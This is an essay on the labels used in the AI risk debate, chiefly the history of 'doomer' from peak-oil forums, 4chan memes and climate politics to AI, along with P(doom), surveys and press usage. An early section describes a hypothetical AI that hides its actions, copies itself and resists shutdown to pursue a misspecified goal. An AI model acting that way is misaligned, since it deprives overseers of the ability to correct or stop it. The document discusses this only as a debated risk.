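# "Doomer", "decel" and other labels for camps in the AI debate

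## The debate and the groups in it

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how powerful it will become, how dangerous it is and how fast companies should build it, and they have many names for each other. A "doomer" thinks that AI may kill everyone or cause a comparable disaster. A "decel", short for "decelerationist", supposedly wants technology to slow down. An "accelerationist" wants it to go as fast as possible, a "safetyist" prefers caution, and a "booster" oversells what the technology can do. People use "Luddite", after the English machine-breakers of the 1810s, for anyone who seems to dislike the machines themselves. Some of these names are insults, some people proudly apply them to themselves, and speakers rarely agree on whom they cover.

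### What people disagree about

One disagreement is over how capable AI will become, and how soon. The usual milestones are artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can match people at most mental work, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought that existing methods could produce it. Roughly one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and their answers quickly became dated. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), reported "breathtaking leaps" within a year in AI's autonomy, its hacking ability and its usefulness for AI research.

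People also disagree about whether anyone could control such a system. Some worry that developers will give an AI a goal that differs a little from what they really want. The AI would work out that it cannot reach the goal if someone switches it off, so it would hide what it is doing, copy itself elsewhere and resist shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which kills everyone because people might turn it off. If the AI can also do AI research, it may help to build stronger successors faster than its makers can understand them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes both this danger and a separate one, in which the AI obeys someone who wants a biological weapon. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that today's systems cannot bring about a loss of control.

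Among Field's respondents, 51% expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, while 35% agreed that we can always just turn off a system that behaves badly. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a comparison of experts' arguments about AI risk, traces the dispute over extinction to different forecasts and beliefs about causes, not to different views on which outcomes are desirable.

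Which harms deserve attention first is more a matter of values. In *Casting new light on the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’* (University of Edinburgh, November 2023), Helfrich called existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, "largely a bugbear and a distraction". Helfrich pointed instead to harms AI already causes: psychological damage to the gig workers who sanitise AI models, biased output, and a heavy water and carbon footprint. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the distraction argument, which holds that money, talent and attention are finite, so whatever goes to a speculative catastrophe does not go to people who are suffering now. They also describe a complaint from the other side, that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" often give an engineer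 nothing specific to build.

Some people refuse to choose between the camps. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs a non-profit that works on large-scale AI risks, called for work on present and future harms together. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (September 2026) reports on security experts who wanted tighter oversight because of incidents already on record, whatever one thinks about extinction.

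People also disagree about whether to slow down. Field offered four answers: never build AGI, build it eventually but not soon, build it soon but not as fast as possible, or go as fast as possible. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". Beyond that, Field found little consensus, even within a single profession. The people who build AI don't all want speed either. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is at the opposite end of the debate. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 listed the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress.

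A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others. Someone may expect superintelligence within a few years and think it will be easy to control. Someone else may not expect it that soon but still want strict rules for the AI on sale today.

### The groups

The AI safety community works to prevent accidents and catastrophes from advanced AI. Roytburg and Miller trace its ideas to Bostrom and to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a superintelligence might escape human oversight. A later list of technical problems, such as systems that exploit loopholes in their training rewards, turned those ideas into an engineering programme.

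The AI ethics community works on harms such as bias, surveillance and the exploitation of labour. Its researchers tend to blame a failure on the institutions around the system and ask whose values the system serves, while safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified goal. The boundary between the two groups is rough. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses the two names "for the sake of convenience" and notes that some people count alignment, the effort to make AI follow human values, as a third camp.

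Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, and it is a major funder of AI safety work. The rationalists are a community that grew up around blogs and LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded in 2009. They try to think more clearly using probability theory. Both groups overlap heavily with AI safety and with each other, though some members of each don't identify with the other.

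Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that named itself on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want AI development to go ahead unhindered and to speed up. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world*, from November 2023, described Andreessen as its leader. It also counted the researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng as apparent sympathisers because they had argued for lighter regulation, a much weaker position than e/acc's.

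Sceptics doubt that AI is, or soon will be, as powerful as its admirers and alarmists suppose. Helfrich observed in 2023 that people who hoped for AGI and people who feared it both believed it was close, a belief Helfrich did not share. Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. Sceptics and AI ethics researchers are often the same people, but someone can think AI is very powerful and still put present harms first.

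Roytburg and Miller measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They classified 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword and looked at who had written with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed inside one community, and 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two. Yet about half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields, so the communities seem to be divided more by whom researchers work with than by what they write about.

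### P(doom)

P(doom) is a person's estimated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. *What is "p(doom)"?* explains that the figure expresses a degree of belief. Someone who gives 20% does not mean that doom has happened in a fifth of past cases or that it is inevitable. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts such figures with the work of John Graunt, a merchant who went through London's parish death records in 1662 and found that roughly 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could redo Graunt's calculations, but nobody can do that for P(doom).

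The term "p(doom)" began as a rationalist in-joke. Its earliest known use is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left on LessWrong on 25 May 2009. Tyler, who was not a doomer, was discussing predictions of the end of the world in general and wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). One reason Tyler suggested was that frightening people is a good way to get attention. The term reached a wide public only in 2023, when famous researchers began to give their own estimates, and people now use it to tell doomers from everyone else.

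Those numbers are hard to compare. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) defines P(doom) as the probability that AI destroys humanity, while Axios notes that other people also count the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that many experts give no time limit, and that their estimates depend heavily on what they assume about the course of AI development and the response to it.

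A little arithmetic makes the trouble plain. Suppose that doom can come only through superintelligence. Then

P(doom) = P(superintelligence) × P(doom | superintelligence),

where the last term is the probability of doom given that somebody builds a superintelligence. A person who is certain that superintelligence is coming, and gives it a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, has a P(doom) of 10%. A person who gives superintelligence a 20% chance of ever arriving, and even odds of catastrophe if it does, also gets 10%. They have the same number and would disagree about nearly everything else, including how urgent the matter is.

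Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to make modern AI possible, has given an estimate of P(doom), but he also told CNN that anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess". Some people who know the term well complain that quoting a number has become a way to signal membership in a group. People with a high P(doom) are sometimes called "doomers", but there is no agreed threshold for the label.

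### How the argument became public

The debate among AI specialists gained a wider audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025) reports that it soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history.

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not. They said they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". The first 1,100 or so signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture (Fortune, 2023). The list later passed 31,000 names. The letter covered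 propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, and it cites both Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a well-known AI ethics paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems. No leader from Meta signed it. The Economist remarked that none of the companies behind the statement then paused its own work.

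The crisis at OpenAI did the most to bring the two camps into the news. On 17 November 2023 the company's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). The announcement did not mention a dispute over safety or speed. More than 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. The Economist acknowledged that the board's reasons were unclear but still interpreted the affair as a battle between "doomers" and "boomers", its word for people who play down the danger and stress the benefits. The details in its own account fit that division badly, because Altman seemed to sympathise with both sides and the split also followed commercial interests. The early leaders sold access to closed models, while many of the firms trying to catch up preferred open-source ones, which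 anybody can download and modify.

The subject reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios.

### Labels and what to ask of them

An imposed label is a name that outsiders give to a group, such as "decel", and a self-chosen label is one that its members pick, such as "e/acc". The targets of an insult can also adopt it as their own name, which weakens the insult. This is called reclamation. In 1906 a journalist at the *Daily Mail* coined "suffragette" to belittle the militant campaigners for women's votes in Britain. The campaigners adopted the word, and in 1912 they made it the title of their newspaper.

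Sorting means that separate opinions cluster into a few exclusive groups, so that one opinion predicts the rest. Field's survey found some sorting. Respondents who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people overstate the catastrophic risks, that an off switch will always work, and that AGI should come soon. The links were fairly weak, though. Field linked two answers if their correlation reached 0.25, on a scale where 1 means that one answer fully predicts the other, so many respondents must have held mixed views.

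Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the people on the other side, rather than disagreement with their views. Two colleagues can disagree widely about P(doom) and remain on good terms. Field wrote that the online debate had "begun to turn tribal" and gave "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples of the name-calling, but the survey asked about beliefs and did not measure hostility.

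The same questions apply to each label. Who coined it, and was that person naming friends or opponents? Who uses it now, and for whom? Which different views does it group together? The Economist, for example, counted Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, among the doomers, a word that also covers people who want Anthropic to stop. Do the people it names reject the label, accept it, or turn it to their own use?

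## How "doomer" came to be used of people worried about AI

"Doomer" is several centuries older than the argument about AI. In early English a doom was a law or a judgment, so a doomer was someone who passed sentence, such as a judge. By the fifteenth century "doom" could also mean destiny, usually an unhappy one, and "doomer" later came to mean someone who foretold it. Merriam-Webster's entry for "doomer" quotes the Elizabethan playwright Robert Greene. After that, writers seldom used the word until the mid-2000s, when it came back among people who feared that oil would run out.

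### Peak oil

"Peak oil" is the moment when world oil production reaches its maximum and starts to fall. In the 2000s many people who thought this moment was close argued on message boards about what would follow. On 23 February 2005 a member of one board listed its best posters and, for fun, labelled them optimists, moderates or doomers. Optimists expected no effects, moderates expected serious ones that people would survive, and doomers thought it was "all over for the human race". The list seems to contain the earliest known use of the word in this sense. That September someone added "doomer" to Urban Dictionary, with the sample sentence "I used to be a doomer, but then I remembered how to add."

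Some people called themselves doomers, and others tried to talk them out of it. In March 2005 one forum member told another that doomers "slink into their holes", and that someone who had written a book and hundreds of posts was plainly a fighter. The member argued that nobody who thought all effort was futile would go to that much trouble.

In Peak Oil Debunked's *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (2006), a writer who signed as "Doctor Doom" described being persuaded by a website called Life After the Oil Crash. Its author argued that it was too late to switch from oil, because switching would itself take energy, and that billions would starve without oil to grow their food. "I became a doomer", Doctor Doom wrote, or at least "sort-of a doomer", since giving up was not in the writer's nature. Doctor Doom warned friends and family, bought a small motorbike to save fuel and kept reading about other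 energy sources.

Doctor Doom soon found at least two kinds of doomer. Fatalists thought there was nothing to do but wait for the end. "Powerdowners" looked forward to a new agrarian age after industrial civilisation had gone. Both groups were certain that modern life would end, and their certainty eventually drove Doctor Doom away. The doomers had rejected the alternatives to oil one by one, without asking whether several of them together could replace it. They now considered Doctor Doom an optimist, by which they meant anyone who did not think collapse was inevitable.

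Hemenway (2010), in *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism*, an essay with a 2006 copyright date, wrote that many people in the peak-oil community "chafe at the label of doomer", but admitted that a lot of them had an apocalyptic bent. When Hemenway suggested that peak oil might bring only widespread unemployment and hardship, hundreds of people wrote in to accuse Hemenway of naive optimism. Hemenway attributed this to a story that Western culture had inherited from Judaism and Christianity, in which a corrupt world ends in catastrophe and a chosen few start again. Secular people, Hemenway argued, were retelling it with oil in place of God. Hemenway added that the doomers might still be right this time.

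By the end of the decade newspapers were writing about doomers. *Meet The Doomers* (Bull, 2009) relayed a Toronto Star profile of two survivalists, which called the movement's best-known writers "the high priests of the doomer set". The word was no longer used only about oil by 2011, when a Canadian financial blogger was using "doomers" for people who expected house prices to collapse.

### The cartoon that rhymes with "boomer"

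"Doomer" next became the name of a cartoon character. Users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, redraw a crude cartoon face called Wojak as different types of people. Know Your Meme's *30-Year-Old Boomer* traces one of these types, a thirty-year-old man as set in his ways as a Baby Boomer, to 7 April 2018. On 16 September that year somebody posted a younger counterpart, the Doomer, who is 23, depressed, alcoholic and at high risk of opioid addiction. Know Your Meme places the first post in 4chan's business section, although other accounts name a different part of the site.

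More rhymes followed. MEL Magazine's *4chan’s ‘Doomer’ Memes Are a Strange Frontier in Online Extremism* describes the "zoomer", who plays Fortnite, and the "bloomer", who has a positive outlook, but finds that the depressed men on 4chan identified only with the doomer. The doomer is defined by his belief that change isn't possible and so nothing matters. He despairs mostly about his own life, and need not have a theory about oil or anything else.

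4chan's users may not have known the peak-oil word, since the rhyme with "boomer" and "Zoomer" would have been enough to suggest "doomer". According to Merriam-Webster, those two words probably influenced today's use. But they can't account for the word's origin, because people on the oil forums had been calling each other doomers for thirteen years when the cartoon appeared. The cartoon introduced the word to a much younger audience and associated it with a young man in a dark beanie who has stopped trying. The rhyme reappeared in the AI debate when The Economist contrasted "doomers" with "boomers".

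### Climate doomers and doomer optimists

In climate politics, a doomer is someone who thinks it is too late to avert catastrophe. The novelist Jonathan Franzen argued this in a 2019 New Yorker essay, "What If We Stopped Pretending?", and the commentary on it introduced many readers to the word. Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, had argued something similar in *Deep Adaptation*, a self-published paper in which he told people to prepare for a near-term breakdown of civilisation. Readers had downloaded the paper more than half a million times by March 2020, and some of them called themselves climate doomers.

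Many people who use "climate doomer" as a criticism are themselves alarmed about the climate. The climate scientist Michael Mann called Bendell's paper "pseudo-scientific nonsense" and argued that doomism leads to the same inaction as denying climate change. The writer Genevieve Guenther, whom Merriam-Webster quotes, divides doomers into people who misread the science as a forecast of certain collapse, people who think only they can face the truth, and people who despair because the powerful seem happy to let the world burn. Guenther has the most sympathy for the last group and wants them to call their elected officials.

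A few people accepted the forecast but tried to avoid the despair. The sociologist Ashley Colby coined "doomer optimism" out of conversations with Jason Snyder, a university instructor in North Carolina. They explained it on a podcast dated 4 February 2022 (Metacast, *Currents 049*, 2022). The host had been seeing the phrase for about a year by then, so it goes back to roughly 2021. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 049*, the term meant admitting that humanity faces grave dangers while refusing to become fatalistic about them. Colby found environmentalist circles full of people who were anxious, stuck and having no fun. The remedy was practical experiment, often on a small farm. She and Snyder also invited others to write their own short manifestos and received nearly thirty.

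Colby and Snyder only partly reclaimed the word. They were happy to be doomers only with "optimist" attached, presumably because "doomer" alone would have suggested that they had given up. Snyder's worries were mostly ecological, but he mentioned that other people focused on the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI escapes human control. By early 2022, then, a person could already be a doomer about AI.

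### The first AI doomers

It is unclear who first called someone a doomer for worrying about AI. The word would have come easily to readers of LessWrong, where people had been writing "p(doom)" since 2009. Yudkowsky gave them a further reason to use it in April 2022, when he declared on the forum that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and should instead try to die with slightly more dignity.

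A LessWrong thread called *Convince me that humanity isn't doomed by AGI* seems to date from the same spring. One commenter objected that "the AI doomer side" offered a complicated argument with lots of maths and handwaving. This may be among the earliest uses of the label, but the comment could have been posted long after the thread began.

The dates are much firmer from March 2023. An episode of SSC Podcast (2023), released on 25 March, is a reading of an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who listed various people's estimates of the risk. Most were at or below even odds, and Alexander's own was about 33%. Alexander apologised for struggling to think of "other doomers" who were famous and had given a number. The essay doesn't explain the word, so Alexander must have expected the audience to know it, and it must have already been in use for some time.

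On 2 April the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether he counted as a "doomer" if he doubted that robots would take over the world but feared that AI-written misinformation would undermine democracy. Around the same time, a reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's TIME essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* disagreed with "AI doomers" but still put the risk of ruin at about 1%.

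On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people work on AI safety, the word usually meant someone more pessimistic about AI than the writer. *Positive visions for AI* uses "doomers", in quotation marks, for colleagues who believe the existential risk is very high and so think about little except preventing extinction. The post dates from April 2023 or later, because it mentions Google DeepMind, a name the company took that month. *Some reasons to not say Doomer* recounts that its writer had assumed a doomer was someone with a P(doom) above about 80%, then asked around at a party and found that other people understood the word differently.

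### In the press

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media hostility to the technology industry, tried to define "doomer" in *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, published in Techdirt in April 2023. The pause letter had just come out, and Yudkowsky had written in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Weiss-Blatt thought the press was promoting panic, and she listed six signs of a doomer. In her account, doomers make up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, offer no evidence for them and have consumed too much science fiction. She wrote that they also say AI must be stopped, that only they and a few others can stop it, and that frightened people should therefore give them money. The policy analyst Adam Thierer added a seventh sign, that doomers ignore the downsides of what they propose.

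A person had to meet all seven criteria to qualify. Weiss-Blatt judged that Yudkowsky and the technology critic Tristan Harris did, and that Marcus did not. Someone can apply this definition only after deciding that the scenarios are made up and the evidence is missing, which is what the two sides disagree about. The definition also fits poorly with the rest of the article, where the first person Weiss-Blatt presents among the "influential figures" behind AI doomerism is Sam Altman, who was building the technology and had not asked anyone to stop it.

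Critics of AI doomers made the same complaints that Doctor Doom had made about peak-oil doomers in 2006. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "AI doomism" was becoming indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion, and Weiss-Blatt compared doomers to doomsday cultists. One reader of the article added that doomers all cited each other as experts, a habit Doctor Doom had called a "circular support system" among the peak-oil doomers.

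Larger outlets soon followed. The Atlantic published Matteo Wong's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* in 2023, and TheWrap published *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* in early November, a week after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. TheWrap's headline puts no quotation marks around AI Doomers, but the text still refers to "the so-called AI Doomers". The article allows that they might have reached their conclusions in good faith, which makes it much more charitable than Weiss-Blatt's checklist.

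Reporters have since become less cautious with the word, though not uniformly. In January 2025 Benj Edwards of Ars Technica put "AI doomers" in quotation marks and attributed the phrase to critics. That August, The Atlantic's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) used the word without quotation marks or attribution, while taking the people it names fairly seriously. It argues that their underlying concerns "have become harder to dismiss" now that chatbots seem to drive some users into psychosis. It also claims that the doomers "went mainstream practically overnight" in 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, but the press seems to have picked up the word itself the following spring.

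At the end of 2026 the word is common in headlines, mostly on articles that argue against the people it names. On 2 December the news aggregator RealClearPolitics listed an essay by Eric Levitz of Vox as *The Case for Optimism and the Trouble With AI Doomers* (2026). The web address of the linked copy has only "the case for optimism in the age of AI", so the aggregator may have added "doomers". About a week earlier the psychologist Steven Pinker had published a long essay on the difference between "AI safety" and "AI doom", and the magazine Quillette gave it a web address ending in "doomerism" (Pinker, 2026, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*). Lichtenberg's headline in Fortune about the public alarm that autumn used the phrase "AI doomer moment", which was closer to plain description.

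These few examples suggest that "doomer" has become an ordinary noun that writers no longer feel they have to explain, but that it still isn't neutral. Merriam-Webster's entry, last updated in July 2025, notes that people tend to use it negatively, for someone who has given up or is too pessimistic about something that isn't hopeless.

### Three meanings, and the charge of fatalism

When people say "AI doomer" today, they may mean someone who thinks extinction is plausible enough to justify attention and some sacrifice to prevent it. In this sense, everyone who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement is a doomer, including the company heads who signed. Others reserve the word for someone who thinks extinction is highly probable. This describes Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, who expect efforts to prevent extinction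 to fail but think they are worth making. The word can also mean someone who thinks extinction is inevitable and not worth trying to prevent. This is the usual meaning in climate politics, but very few people hold this view about AI.

"Plausible" and "highly probable" differ in degree, but "inevitable" also implies that action can't help, which does not follow from a high estimate of the risk. Suppose one person thinks a treaty would cut the risk from 90% to 80%, and another thinks it would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. Both expect a reduction of ten percentage points, so the more pessimistic person has just as much reason to campaign for the treaty.

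Critics have extended the charge of fatalism to people worried about AI. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* pairs Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who wrongly predicted mass famine in 1968, and calls them "both fatalists". It cites Yudkowsky's remark that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. His talk of dying with dignity could also support the charge. But a year later he was asking governments to shut down AI development everywhere, by force if necessary, which a fatalist would have no reason to do. Weiss-Blatt was alarmed by how much Yudkowsky wanted to do.

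"Doomer" therefore has almost the opposite use in the AI debate from its use in the climate debate. Climate campaigners use it for people who agree about the danger but have stopped trying. In the AI debate, people who doubt the danger often use it for those who are campaigning. Many AI doomers are also enthusiastic about technology in general and make an exception for advanced AI, unlike the powerdowners of the oil forums, who were glad to see industrial civilisation go.

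Some people use the term more loosely. In September 2026 Burgess wrote "Enough with the doomerism!" in *Young people should be optimistic about AI*, referring to fears about jobs. The post cites an estimate by The Economist that AI had created about a million American jobs and destroyed about 200,000. Occasionally "AI doomer" refers to someone with almost the opposite view from Yudkowsky's, who thinks that AI itself is doomed and will never become very capable.

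The more common confusion is over whether doomers have given up. Merriam-Webster defines doomers as people who often believe that "nothing can be done", yet it illustrates the word with Edwards's sentence in Ars Technica about prominent people who had backed a California bill to regulate AI, and whose critics called them "AI doomers".

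## Refusing, accepting and replacing the name "doomer"

The fullest case against the word is *Some reasons to not say Doomer*, a 2023 post by a LessWrong member who posts as Ruby and is close to the people the word describes. Ruby thought that on balance "doomer" made people think less clearly, but did not ask them to stop using it and invited readers to point out what the post had missed.

Ruby's main worry was that the word turns an opinion into an identity. Someone who says "on the evidence I have, AI will probably kill us" can change their mind after reading something new. This is harder for someone known as a doomer, because friends and opponents have come to expect certain views from them. People also tend to believe what those around them believe, so pessimists and optimists about AI already form clusters, and naming these clusters can easily turn them into tribes. Ruby had recently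 begun to hear "foomer" as well.

One reader objected that every name for a group does this. Ruby answered that rationalists and effective altruists chose their own names, which describe broad outlooks that people seldom abandon. "Doomer" refers to a much narrower belief about what AI will do, and people keep getting new evidence about that.

Ruby also disliked the word because outsiders had picked it. People who fitted the description seldom called themselves doomers, while their critics on Twitter used the word constantly, often with a sneer. Ruby acknowledged that this might have an innocent explanation, since people who agree with one another hardly need a word for their shared view. Still, in most settings it would seem hostile to call people by a name they hadn't chosen and mostly hadn't adopted. The similarity of "doomer" to "boomer", by then a common put-down for the old and out of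 touch, made this worse.

Ruby's poll at the party was tiny, and the definitions differed only moderately, but if guests at the same party can't agree on what "doomer" means, newspaper readers probably won't either. Ruby suggested replacing the word with a description, such as "people who put the chance of doom at 80% or more" or "people who consider AI a serious worry". The second group is far larger than the first. Ruby thought the length of these phrases might be an advantage, because it would discourage people from talking about each other instead of arguments.

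### The reply from the comments

The best reply came from a commenter who meant to keep using the word "doomer". The commenter wrote that these people were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme, so others would naturally talk about them and need a name for them. They had been the "AI safety community" or the "AI alignment community" until Yudkowsky decided that other people had taken over those names and campaigned for "AI notkilleveryoneism", which hardly anyone adopted. Critics would now be told that "AI safety" was inaccurate and that "doomers" was rude. "If you make me pick one of the two, then I'll pick rude," the commenter concluded, but promised to switch if the group ever agreed on a name.

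This argument is persuasive about the need for a name, but less so in making the doomers entirely responsible for choosing one, because nobody has the authority to choose for them. They belong to no common organisation, and their risk estimates and preferred policies differ widely. An agreed name might not have protected them from a mocking one anyway. The *Daily Mail* mocked women as "suffragettes" even though they already had a respectable name, "suffragists".

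Another commenter defended "doomer" as useful shorthand for a cluster of beliefs common on LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and complained that "AI pessimist" described only the first of them. The shorthand may work between two people who know the cluster, but Ruby's guests evidently had different clusters in mind.

### The replacements

Ruby suggested "AI pessimist" for someone who thinks a bad outcome quite likely, and "AI concerned" for someone who thinks it merely possible but bad enough to worry about. "AI pessimist" covers too many people. A commenter pointed out that Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent AI ethics researchers, are surely pessimists about AI, yet both are "savagely critical" of the doomers. "Pessimist" can also suggest a gloomy temperament. In a later LessWrong discussion, someone who goes by "pessimist" complained that people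 treat it "as if that's my character flaw rather than my considered opinion". "AI concerned" is vaguer still, since it would fit anyone who worries about jobs or fake videos, and it isn't a noun.

"Notkilleveryoneism" has the opposite fault of being too specific. That was presumably its attraction, since nobody working on biased hiring software would claim the name. But it commits its users to the view that AI might kill literally everyone, and some people who fear an AI takeover doubt that it would go that far. One forum commenter advised them to be careful with the word for this reason. It is also long and has no convenient form for a person. Its silliness may have mattered less. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that "junk bond" and "unicorn", the investors' word for a highly valued start-up, had both caught on despite sounding ridiculous.

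The entrepreneur Nevin Freeman proposed "AI prepper". Preppers store food and fuel to get through a disaster, whereas most of the people in question want to prevent one that stored supplies would not help them survive. The name would also have replaced one object of ridicule with another, and preppers somewhat resemble the survivalists of the peak-oil years.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI tried to be more exact, with names for four ranges of P(doom) and separate names, such as "AGI eventualist", for views on whether and when to build AGI. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* recommends these as better defined and says that "doomer" conflates how likely someone thinks extinction is with what they want done about it, which Bensinger's names keep separate. But readers need the definitions to understand the names, so a reporter would have to explain "AGI eventualist" before using it and could use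 the explanation instead. According to the same entry, no alternative to "AI doomer" has gained traction.

A LessWrong post of January 2024, *Stop talking about p(doom)*, predicted that short derogatory words like "doomer" would "handily win the memetic war" against complicated phrases. It put some of the blame on doomers themselves, arguing that their habit of using "p(doom)" as a badge of membership had given outsiders something easy to laugh at.

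Brevity can't be the whole explanation, because "AI pessimist" is short enough. "Doomer" was also already familiar, and a stranger could roughly guess from it what the person fears. Anyone proposing a replacement would also have to persuade journalists, who already had a word that worked, and opponents, who had no reason to give up an insulting one.

### People who refuse it

Late in 2025 the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety for an MIT Technology Review article. They included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board when it fired Sam Altman. Lovely reprinted the article's opening in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. According to Lovely, many such people prefer to call themselves advocates for AI safety rather than "literal doomsayers".

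This is Lovely's impression, not a count of answers, and almost anyone would deny being a literal doomsayer. But it weakens the commenter's complaint that "AI safety" was no longer available. Yudkowsky had given up the name, but many of the others apparently had not. Despite their preference, the article begins "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer" and keeps using the word, though it treats them with respect.

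Some interviewees were more bothered by what critics thought doomers believed. OpenAI had released GPT-5 that August to widespread disappointment, and critics in Washington said this proved the doomers wrong. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that the argument "isn't about imminence". Toner said that even if AGI might take 30 years, a lot of people should be working on the problem now.

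Gary Marcus refuses the name because he accepts the definition that Russell rejects. In April 2023 he had wondered aloud whether he counted as a doomer. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he says that he "is not a 'doomer'", though he wants society to work much harder on AI safety and thinks that even ten or twenty years would be a short time to prepare. The doomers of his title are people who say that AGI is almost here. Marcus blames them for making the AI companies far more powerful than they deserve to be, since governments and investors take a company very seriously if it might be about to build a superintelligence. Russell would not necessarily be a doomer by this definition either.

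MIRI staff fit even the stricter definitions of "doomer", but they object to the word, not the belief. Harlan Stewart, who works on the institute's communications, discussed the term in February 2026 on a podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Liron Shapira. In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Shapira said that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI "really hate" the term and regard it as a weapon against them. Stewart, speaking only for himself, said he was "not a fan". He tried not to spread the word, but he sympathised with journalists who needed a short name for an unfamiliar group, and he thought that fighting it was probably hopeless.

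Stewart and Shapira were much angrier about how Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had used "doomerism" in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology". Amodei, whom The Economist had counted among the doomers in 2023, defined doomerism as the belief that doom is inevitable and called it quasi-religious, without naming anyone who held it. Stewart said that if he believed that, he would simply relax. He put the risk at over 90% if somebody built a superintelligence with current methods, but at about 75% overall, because people might decide not to build it. Shapira allowed that some doomers really are religious, but accused Amodei of lumping them all together to avoid the strongest argument.

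### People who call themselves doomers

Shapira is the most conspicuous person to have adopted the name. He calls himself an AI doomer, meaning that he gives roughly even odds of catastrophe, and he calls his podcast "Doom Debates". In the show's listing, *Doom Debates!*, he invites people "to talk about the end of the world". He asks every guest for their P(doom), and a jingle accompanies the question. When Senator Bernie Sanders began to speak about the danger, Shapira welcomed him aboard the "Doom Train" in *Live Q&A*. The episode's web address includes the phrase "goes doomer" about Sanders, though he doesn't seem to have asked for the label.

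Shapira thinks the label is workable because the idea behind it doesn't put ordinary people off. He estimates that roughly three quarters of people with no technical background nod along when he suggests that AI might go rogue and kill everyone. Some passers-by agreed when he interviewed them on camera. He conceded that they may not worry about it much. This is some evidence that the public will listen to a doomer, but he was testing reactions to the idea, not to the word. Someone might agree that AI could kill everyone and still not want to hear more from a person introduced as a doomer.

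A more sober example is the programmer Fernando Borretti's September 2026 essay *The Education of a Doomer*, in which he set out "how and why I went from AI optimist to AI doomer". He went through his old beliefs one at a time and explained what had changed his mind. He used to reason that automation had eliminated nearly all the jobs of 1790 and left everyone better off, so people would find something to do after AGI too. If they didn't, he thought, they could live on a universal basic income, a prospect he rather liked, having once enjoyed a spell of unemployment.

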